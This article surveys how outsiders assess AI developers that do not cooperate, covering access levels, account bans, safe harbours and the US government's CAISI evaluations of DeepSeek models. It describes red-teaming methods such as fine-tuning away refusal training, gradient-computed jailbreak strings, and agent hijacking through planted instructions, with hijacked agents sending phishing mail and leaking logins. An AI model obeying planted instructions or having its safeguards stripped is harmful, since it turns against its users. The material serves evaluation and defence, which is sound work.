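# Outside assessments of AI developers that do not cooperate

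## What outside assessors can do without a developer's cooperation

An outside assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer is a test, audit, rating or investigation of the company or its models by people the company neither employs nor commissions. Government institutes, academics, journalists, campaign groups and regulators carry out such assessments. Some developers cooperate, meaning that they voluntarily give assessors early access to a model, a version with its safeguards removed, internal documents, or answers to questions. Others give no such help, which raises the questions of what outsiders can learn about them and whether the findings can change how they behave.

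The main recent cases concern DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese companies that let anyone download their models, and xAI (called SpaceXAI in some reports from 2026), Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Much of the government testing comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

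Assessing a developer without its help is closer to normal practice than it may sound. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. Even evaluators invited by developers often get little time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Assessments done without any cooperation are therefore more fairly compared with these limited evaluations than with financial audits.

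### Kinds of access and routes to evidence

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts its vocabulary for access from software testing. Black-box access lets an assessor send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the assessor the whole model: the weights (the numbers that training fixes and that determine what the model does), the activations (the values it computes while producing an answer) and the gradients (which measure how a small change would shift the output). It also lets the assessor fine-tune the model (train it further). Outside-the-box access, a term the paper coined, covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documentation, deployment details and internal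 test results.

An assessor whom the developer ignores has five routes to evidence, and each reaches a different part of what cooperation could supply.

| Route | Tests before release | Version without safeguards | Training data | Internal deployment | Reasons for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | No | Yes, the assessor can make one | No | No | No |
| Public product or paid interface | No | No | No | No | No |
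| Published documents | Only the firm's own account | Only the firm's own account | What the firm chooses to disclose | What the firm chooses to disclose | Sometimes, in the firm's words |
| Leaks and former staff | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Legal powers | If the law reaches that early | If the law covers it | Often | Often | If someone wrote them down |

### Downloaded weights

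An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Downloading the weights gives an assessor white-box access, which is much more than closed developers give invited testers. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have been most useful for finding harmful behaviour in open models, and that outside evaluators had not yet piloted them on closed ones.

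Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so a tester who asks a finished model for help with a pathogen may learn only that it refuses, and not whether it could help. A closed developer can solve this problem by lending testers a "helpful-only" version that never went through the refusal training. If the weights can be downloaded, a tester can make a similar version herself by training the model a little further on examples of compliance with forbidden requests, and then run her capability test on it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in a large language model.

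Gradients also help testers find jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A black-box tester tries different wordings and observes the responses, while a tester who has the weights can use gradients to calculate which change of wording would push the model furthest towards compliance, make the change, and repeat. The result often looks like gibberish, and a person would be unlikely to find it by hand. It may also work on other models. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, were strings that researchers had computed on an open model. One firm's published weights can therefore help outsiders test another firm's closed product.

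White-box access can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get from transcripts. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that may pander to its users' politics. Conversations can reveal pandering where it happens. An assessor with access to the model's activations, its internal values, can also check whether any classifier can use them to tell self-declared conservatives from self-declared liberals. If none can, the model probably has no basis for treating them differently. These methods are still immature, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has scaled them to a full account of a large model.

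Open weights also have practical advantages. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models because they could attack them on their own machines without having their accounts closed. A downloaded model stays the same, so other groups can repeat a test on it, and assessors do not have to finish before a launch date. Open weights therefore give assessors much of the access that a closed developer can withhold, even if the developer never replies to them. CAISI, for instance, did not need permission to test DeepSeek's models.

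However, assessors who have only the weights lack nearly everything else used to build and run the model. Without the training data, they often cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or whether the test questions were in the data. Fine-tuning is also harder for them because it depends on code and settings that developers may have spent weeks or months selecting, so a poor attempt can understate what the model could do with better fine-tuning. The model also does not behave exactly as it does in the developer's own app, which may add filters and hidden instructions.

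Timing is probably the worst limit, because outsiders get the weights on the day of release, along with everyone else. If they then find something dangerous, copies may already have spread, and fixing the next version will not change those copies.

### A public product or paid interface

Outsiders can use a closed model only through a chatbot, an app, or an application programming interface (API), which lets paying customers' software send requests to the model. This is called black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about a particular system and how it would behave in practice. This seems right for harm to ordinary users. For example, a tester who has seen a product generate forbidden images on request doesn't need the model's weights to prove that it does.

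Outside assessors can also run some tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, without the developer's cooperation. In agent hijacking, someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, that divert the agent from its user's task. A tester can write such a page, send the agent to it and see what the agent does.

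It is harder to draw conclusions from tests that find no failures. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 independently chosen prompts of one kind and sees no failure. She can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such prompts is below about one in a thousand (roughly three divided by the number of trials). A service that handles a million such prompts a day could still fail nearly a thousand times daily. She has also learned nothing about other kinds of prompts. Casper and colleagues make this argument most strongly. They say the space of possible inputs is too large for queries to cover, so black-box testing has proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model. Limits on how many requests an account may send make the problem worse by restricting the number of trials.

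A black-box tester also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot declines a request, a filter may have blocked the question, the model may have refused, or the interface may have cut off the reply. Longpre and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to tell which. The cause matters because a filter may fail, so a model with a dangerous skill behind a filter is less safe than a model without the skill.

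Brundage and colleagues observe that companies often update their systems without giving third parties access for a fresh assessment, so a finding can be out of date within days or weeks. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault.

The two 2024 papers can both be right, despite their titles, because black-box access may be both the least that an audit needs and too little for a rigorous one. Testing a product can give good evidence of a failure but only weak evidence that there are none, and that evidence gets weaker when the developer will not say what has changed since the test.

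### Account bans and legal risk

Testing a product usually requires an account, which the developer can close. Longpre and colleagues examined seven companies' policies in early 2024 and reported that leading developers' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive model flaws, including jailbreaks. They knew of researchers whose accounts had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest work, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the people involved, and they acknowledge that their informal sample omits researchers whom the rules deterred altogether. In the case they do describe, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or refund, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses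 made it hard to open new accounts.

Later but more limited evidence supports the same conclusion. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five had rules on platform abuse, which often covered breaching guardrails and evading bans. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* adds that company policies do not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security.

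A lawsuit is a more remote risk. Testers worry about two American statutes: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201. In an August letter, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued that terms of service are not themselves a technical lock, and that losing an account was only one of several barriers testers met. The Office refused the exemption that October. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), it reasoned that the obstacles came from companies' terms and guidelines, which an exemption would not change. Center for Cybersecurity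 Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* takes a more positive view of the refusal, because the ruling clarified that the researchers' techniques did not violate section 1201 in the first place. Both readings can be true, since the ruling reduced the threat under section 1201 but left the contract between tester and company unchanged.

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its rules on disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend such people's accounts, or at least to let them appeal. Because a malicious user could claim to be a researcher, they suggest having universities or nonprofits vouch for testers in advance, or judging good faith afterwards by what the person did. *The California Report on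 Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter for a safe harbour in March 2024.

Some companies have taken small steps to protect outside researchers. OpenAI widened its own safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the Longpre paper. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a security company, published a standard text that organisations can use to authorise good-faith AI testing. CyberScoop reports that the text builds on a US Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security researchers. An earlier promise gives some reason for caution about such steps. Leading companies pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but the Federation of American Scientists judged in a memo that few had done so almost a year later.

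All these voluntary schemes require the developer to opt in, so a safe harbour does least for people who test companies that do not want to be tested. Without legislation, anyone who probes a closed product against its maker's wishes bears the risk themselves. Testing downloaded weights mostly avoids that risk, although even Meta's Llama 2 licence allowed the company to revoke a user's rights.

### Published documents

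The usual public record of a model's safety is its system card, or model card, in which the developer reports the model's abilities, safety tests and known risks. Developers also publish technical papers, safety policies and terms of use. An assessor can compare these documents, check whether a developer kept a promise to publish, and repeat some of the reported tests on the product or the weights. A missing document is also evidence. For example, outsiders noticed that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card.

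Published documents often lack the details an outside assessor most needs. Brundage and colleagues found that public reports seldom give the exact conditions of a test, and that readers usually cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Some developers report scores only with the safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak. A cooperative developer can offer partial reassurance. OpenAI once attested to METR, an evaluation organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, though METR had to take the company's word for it. A reader of published documents has no such statement to rely on.

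A company's documents also tend to describe the model it sells, and may include little about a stronger model that only its staff use.

### Leaks and former staff

That gap is one reason to listen to insiders. Developers may run their most dangerous systems only internally or give them only to selected customers, and Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm without ever appearing in a public product. They also describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Assessors cannot learn from testing a finished model that a manager overruled a warning, but they might learn it from an email or a former employee.

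A person who leaks information chooses what to reveal, may have a grievance, and may have seen only one part of the company. Journalists often cannot publish a document in full without exposing its source, so readers have to trust the journalist's selection. A second laboratory cannot rerun an anonymous account as it could a benchmark. Assessors also cannot plan on getting a leak, because whether one appears depends on how safe employees feel. *Frontier AI Auditing* draws the lesson from aviation that people report hazards reliably only if they are protected from retaliation. Leaks are most persuasive when they include dated documents and when other evidence, such as a product test, points to the same fault.

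### Legal powers

A regulator can demand information and punish a firm that refuses to provide it. Under Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a data protection authority may order a company to supply any information the authority needs for its tasks. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient. In principle, such powers can cover everything a closed developer withholds, including training data and the written reasons for a decision.

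Each power applies only to certain subjects and within a certain territory. A privacy regulator can ask where personal data came from, but it has no obvious authority to ask whether a model can help make a weapon. A company with no office or assets in the country may decide it can ignore a regulator's request. Governments can also withdraw these powers. In 2024, Casper and colleagues cited a US executive order that required developers of certain models to share test results with the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

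Answers that a regulator compels still need checking. A firm's lawyers will tend to answer as narrowly as the question's wording allows, and the regulator may keep the reply confidential, in which case the public sees only a decision or a fine. *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves its highest level of assurance for audits that can rule out significant deception by the company, and says such audits are not yet feasible even when the company is willing to cooperate.

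### Four kinds of non-cooperation

Developers have reasons to keep assessors out, some of them legitimate. Charnock and colleagues cite the risk that testers leak trade secrets or details of safeguards, and the staff time needed to supervise them. Casper and colleagues add that developers may want to avoid exposing poor performance or careless risk management, and the legal liability that could follow. Both groups argue that confidentiality agreements, on-site work and controlled interfaces would address most of the security concerns. Outsiders can usually only guess at a developer's motive, but they can more easily establish how it responded to a particular request. These responses take four forms.

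A refusal is the clearest form of non-cooperation, because the developer was asked and said no, perhaps with a reason that others can examine. Silence is weaker evidence of intent, since the letter may have gone to the wrong office or a reporter may have allowed only an hour for comment. Some firms answer only when a regulator invokes a legal power, and only as far as that power extends. In the remaining cases there is no record of a request. The assessor may never have asked, since anyone can download open weights without contacting the developer, or may have asked without saying so publicly. These cases should not be called refusals, though they are easy to confuse with them because the published assessments look much the same.

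These labels apply to a company's response to a particular request, not to the company as a whole. One company may ignore a campaign group, answer a scientific journal and fight a regulator in the same year. Companies that publish their models' weights are harder to label, because assessors can learn most of what they could want to know about the model from the weights, but nothing about the company.

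### Six questions about influence

A change of practice is a repair to a product, a new disclosure, a new internal procedure, or a new readiness to cooperate. It is hard to establish whether an assessment caused one, because nobody can observe what the firm would have done without the assessment. Six questions help in judging this, but they do not add up to a score. The case for influence is weak if the change merely came after the assessment. It is strong if the change also fits the assessment closely and comes with an acknowledgement.

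1. Did practice change? A promise does not count by itself. The best evidence is the same test on the product before and after, or a document that did not exist previously.

2. Did it change after the assessment? The date that matters is when the firm learned of the finding, which may be well before publication. Researchers who follow disclosure rules usually keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days, so a repair can come before the published report and still be a response to it.

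3. Does the change match the finding? If testers reported one unusual fault and the firm repaired that fault, coincidence becomes unlikely. A general announcement about safety fits almost any criticism. Close matches need care too, because a developer can train a model on the published examples and leave the underlying weakness in place.

4. Does the firm give the assessment as its reason? This is the most direct evidence available, but it can mislead either way. A firm facing lawsuits may avoid admitting that a critic was right, and another may credit a respected critic for something it had already planned.

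5. What else could explain it? Other regulators, press coverage, customers, a competitor's example or a new law may have pushed in the same direction. Sometimes the firm was about to replace the model anyway. Where several assessors pressed on one fault in the same few weeks, it may be impossible to say more than that the pressure as a whole worked.

6. Did it last? A product can return to its old behaviour with the next update, and a firm that published one safety report may skip the following one. For open-weight models the old version stays in circulation whatever the developer does, so the place to look is the next release.

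## The US government's tests of DeepSeek models

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became widely known outside China in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of R1 and two later DeepSeek models. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), this was the first time a government agency had issued a comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models. CAISI published a second evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026.

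CAISI tested the DeepSeek models because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to study leading Chinese models and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the official summary of the 2025 report.

### What CAISI tested in 2025

The DeepSeek models were R1, its May 2025 update, R1-0528, and V3.1, released that August. CAISI compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models: GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and gpt-oss, the only one of the four American models with downloadable weights. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and 13 of these measured performance. Some of the 19 were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private.

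Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of querying the developers' services. That can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of the other three. CAISI's results therefore describe the DeepSeek models that a business would download and build into its own product, not DeepSeek's app. In a later report on another Chinese model, NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI warned that tests run through the developers' own interfaces might give different results, especially tests of security and safeguards.

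### How often the DeepSeek models failed

In CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed planted malicious instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents running on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details, all in a simulated environment.

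A ratio of 12 doesn't show how often the attacks work. A twelvefold increase from 0.1% would be a nuisance, but one from 5% would make an agent unfit for anything sensitive. Press accounts of the full report give some of the missing rates. Ticong writes that R1 tried to send out two-factor codes, the one-time codes that confirm a login, in 37% of tests, against 4% for American models. Daily Security Review's undated trade article *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts and the leading American model produced none.

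These rates come from single tasks and from R1 and V3.1, so the ratios between them may differ from the average ratio of 12 for R1-0528. For example, 37% is about nine times 4%. The rates suggest that the problem was large in absolute terms and that the American agents were not safe. If the 4% failure rate held outside the simulation, someone who planted the same instructions in the mailboxes of 1,000 agents could expect about 40 to follow them.

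The gap was wider in the jailbreaking tests. When CAISI used a common, publicly available jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong gives compliance rates of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models on requests about phishing, malware and other restricted uses.

How much this matters depends on who is using the model. A criminal who has removed the refusal training from a downloaded copy does not need a jailbreak. CAISI therefore called the jailbreak results in its GLM-5.2 report a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model, and the same reasoning applies to gpt-oss. The 94% figure is more informative for a business that offers its customers a DeepSeek model, or for anyone worried about unskilled users who use the model on someone else's server.

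A jailbroken model may also respond without giving any useful information, so CAISI scored the relevant detail in each answer separately in its GLM-5.2 tests. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. Ticong describes the DeepSeek models' answers in 2025 as detailed, which makes the 94% compliance rate more worrying than it would be on its own.

### Political answers

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The test consisted of 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. In a later evaluation with an expanded set of questions, NIST (2025) described the score as the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answer aligns with.

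The absolute rates are much lower than the hijacking and jailbreak figures. Ticong puts V3.1 at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models. The fourfold ratio is therefore relative to a low American rate, and in English V3.1's rate is roughly double that of the American models.

Other researchers have found censorship in the weights of DeepSeek's R1, where it remains when somebody downloads the model, unlike a filter in DeepSeek's app. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an overview from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), cites R1dacted, a study whose researchers ran R1 locally and found censorship in the model as well as in the product. It also cites a 2025 study that found party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism. Running a private copy therefore keeps a user's questions off DeepSeek's servers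 but does not remove the political slant from the answers.

### Performance and cost in 2025

The best American model beat DeepSeek's strongest model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 74% and V3.1 scored 40%, according to Ticong. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, V3.1 scored 55% and the American models scored between 63% and 67%.

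CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to perform at a similar level across the 13 performance benchmarks, which was less expected given DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs more tokens or more attempts to finish a job. CAISI counted the cost of the whole job, including retries and calls to outside tools. It chose GPT-5-mini to try to match V3.1's ability and, according to Daily Security Review, acknowledged the limits of that comparison. The result applies only to those two models at their 2025 prices.

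### The V4 Pro evaluation

In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the cost result largely reversed. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither much worse on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare the two, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

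DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for fresh input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens), less for output ($3.48 against $4.50), and about a fifth as much for input already stored on its servers. Which model costs less therefore depends on the task. CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so its comparison leaves out money spent on failed attempts.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, followed by an overall score.

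| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
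| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall capability score | All five | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table partly supports both assessments. On the six benchmarks covering science, mathematics and SWE-Bench Verified, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four and trailed it by one and five points on the other two. On PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity test, none of which were in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind.

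One possible explanation is that V4 Pro had seen the well-known public tests, or similar material, during training. DeepSeek has disclosed little that would let outsiders check. In a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company describes the training data of V3, an earlier base model, as ordinary web pages and e-books. Web pages can include published test questions. To address this problem, CAISI used tests that developers could not easily have trained on. It built PortBench itself and has not published the tasks, which involve rewriting a program in a different programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes ARC-AGI-2, has shown the semi-private questions to only a few outside parties.

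However, the gap between public and private scores does not by itself show that DeepSeek trained on the tests. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, shows almost the same pattern in software, scoring 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. PortBench may be harder for weaker models. CAISI's 2025 report had also found that developers' own scores tended to be higher than its own, especially in software engineering. It attributed the differences to factors such as the tools and number of tokens each tester allowed, chance, and variations in the data. DeepSeek probably also chose benchmarks on which its model did well, as any company might, and that alone could explain much of the disagreement.

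### How CAISI's capability scale works

The eight-month figure comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for school examinations. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty together, as if the models were pupils and the tasks were exam questions. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and gave each of the five fields equal weight.

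In the version CAISI chose, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It becomes odds = e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The difficulty δ cancels out, so the method assumes that the stronger model's odds are the same multiple of the weaker model's on every task.

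CAISI converts these abilities into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds (3 to the power 460/200). On a task V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 58% of the time. If V4 Pro's success rate is 50%, GPT-5.5's should be about 93%, and if V4 Pro's is 90%, GPT-5.5's should be about 99%.

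In the NIST report on GLM-5.2, CAISI described the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase in the odds. Tripling was a rounded figure, so the factor becomes about 14 instead of 12.5, but the 93% hardly changes. Uncertainty in the scores matters slightly more. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference is 460 points, give or take 40, and the factor is between 10 and 16. V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is only 51 points, which is smaller than its margin of error. CAISI could not really tell which of the two was more capable, which supports its use of GPT-5.4 mini for the cost comparison.

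The table shows much smaller gaps than the factor of 12.5. On PortBench, for example, GPT-5.5's odds are about 4.5 times V4 Pro's, and on PUMaC the two models are level. Averaging explains part of the discrepancy. Suppose V4 Pro has a 10% chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 90% chance on the other half. If GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 times as high on each task, its chances are 58% and 99%. V4 Pro will then score 50% and GPT-5.5 about 79%, so their overall odds will differ by a factor of less than four.

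The method gives each model a single ability, but V4 Pro's abilities look uneven. It is close to the best American models in mathematics and well behind them in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. Giving most of the weight to mathematics would produce a lag shorter than eight months, while giving more weight to cybersecurity might produce a longer one. The cybersecurity evidence on V4 Pro is also thinner, because CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the tasks. The eight-month lag is best read as a summary of five equally weighted fields, and a different choice of fields would change it.

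### Objections to CAISI's methods

The most forceful critic of the 2025 evaluation is Eric Hartford, a developer who openly makes "uncensored" models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls CAISI's report a political attack presented as science, but some of his objections are better than that description suggests.

Hartford complains that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models. He suspects that including them would have shown that open models in general have weaker safeguards, and that DeepSeek's are not unusual. He overlooks that CAISI did include one open American model, gpt-oss. But one model is a small sample, and NIST's summary gives only averages for the American models, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss performed alone. Testing more open models would have made it easier to separate the effects of openness from those of DeepSeek's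 own choices.

CAISI's later work suggests that Hartford's explanation is incomplete. GLM-5.2 is both Chinese and open-weight, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded. CAISI also used software to tailor attacks to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open models, though not for as long as closed American models. An open-weight developer can evidently make its models much harder to hijack if it chooses to. The result also counts against the idea that Chinese models are insecure because they are Chinese.

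Hartford also objects that nobody outside CAISI can verify its private benchmarks. This is a real weakness, because those benchmarks did the most to lower V4 Pro's standing, but publishing the tasks would let developers train on them. CAISI has taken some steps to reduce how much readers must take on trust. NIST states that CAISI committed to its benchmark suite for V4 Pro in advance, so it did not pick tests after seeing which ones the model would fail. CAISI also used the settings DeepSeek recommends, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, to rule out errors in its installation of the model.

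Each of these safeguards is only partial. Committing to a suite in advance prevents CAISI from choosing tests by their results, but the suite could still favour one side, and readers must rely on CAISI's statement that it made the commitment. Reproducing a score on multiple-choice questions is good evidence that the model was running properly, but weaker evidence that CAISI got the best out of V4 Pro on longer tasks, where much depends on the agent software that lets a model use tools. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and token budget, which makes the comparison consistent but could disadvantage a model whose developer had tuned it for different software. Such details can affect scores. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that the developer had supplied.

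Hartford is right that a downloaded model does not send its user's data to China, that people should not confuse the privacy risks of DeepSeek's app with the risks of its weights, and that CAISI reported no backdoors or spyware. But CAISI's main security findings did not depend on the models sending data to China or containing backdoors or spyware. A hijacked agent acts through whatever tools and accounts its user has given it, so it can leak a password as easily from a computer in the US as from one in China.

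When CAISI released the 2025 report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". That language was unlikely to persuade DeepSeek's users to take the findings seriously. NIST's web page for CAISI under its newer name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also lists evaluations of "adversary" systems among the centre's duties, alongside work to ensure American dominance of international standards. An institute with that mandate has an incentive to find fault with Chinese models. CAISI also tested only for Chinese political narratives, as Hartford points out, so its results cannot establish that the American models are politically neutral.

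The incentive does not seem to have determined the results. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on most benchmarks, and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the world's most capable open-weight model at its release. In a review of its own hacking tests, NIST disclosed that GPT-5 had found solutions to Cybench exercises online three times, while DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528 had never done so. Even if CAISI had run each of the 40 exercises only once, those three cases would account for 7.5 percentage points, far less than GPT-5's lead over V3.1. An agency determined to flatter American companies could have withheld all of these findings. The measurements deserve more trust than the press statement that accompanied them, and the public tests deserve the most because other groups can repeat them.

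### DeepSeek's response and its later models

Neither NIST's summary of the 2025 evaluation nor its page on V4 Pro mentions a request from CAISI to DeepSeek or a reply. Regulators, security researchers and journal reviewers did question the company, but separately from CAISI's evaluations.

CAISI could measure the models without DeepSeek's cooperation, but DeepSeek might have explained some of the results. CAISI identified R1-0528 as the most secure of the three models, although V3.1 is newer, so security had not improved steadily from one release to the next even before the evaluation appeared. Outsiders cannot tell from the weights whether DeepSeek had cut back on safety training, changed its methods or failed to notice the difference.

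It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek made its models safer after September 2025. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covers ability and cost but has no results on security or censorship. CAISI did include V4 in the hijacking and safeguard tests for its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant to hijacking than the other open models, and that it answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested. These results place V4 behind a Chinese competitor but do not show whether it was safer than R1 or V3.1.

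The censorship scores do not establish a trend either. CAISI expanded its question set after the first DeepSeek evaluation, and NIST cautioned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones.

The most direct evidence on V4 Pro's safeguards comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused openly harmful requests but that its safeguards failed almost every time against deliberate attempts to get round them. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek's own service, whereas CAISI had tested downloaded weights, so the two results are not a before-and-after measurement. Still, if DeepSeek had tried to fix the weakness that CAISI publicised in September 2025, one would expect some sign of it by May 2026, and FAR.AI's results contain none.

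Other people can repair an open-weight model even if its developer does not. Ticong mentions a version of R1 that Huawei produced with Zhejiang University, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. Even if that is true, it would be a change in Huawei's practice, not DeepSeek's.

Washington was more receptive to the evaluation. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped it would win more support from both parties for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Developers choosing a model had to weigh CAISI's findings against the fact that DeepSeek's models were free to download and already popular. NIST reported that downloads of the models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, though from a low base in the month R1 appeared. DeepSeek had little commercial reason to respond to an American agency while its models were spreading that fast.

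## DeepSeek's responses to regulators, security researchers and journal reviewers

CAISI could publish its findings about DeepSeek's models but could not make the company act on them. Other outsiders had more leverage in 2025, and DeepSeek responded differently to each. Regulators in Italy and South Korea could restrict DeepSeek's service or penalise the company, the security firm Wiz had evidence of an embarrassing leak, and the journal *Nature* could decline to publish DeepSeek's research.

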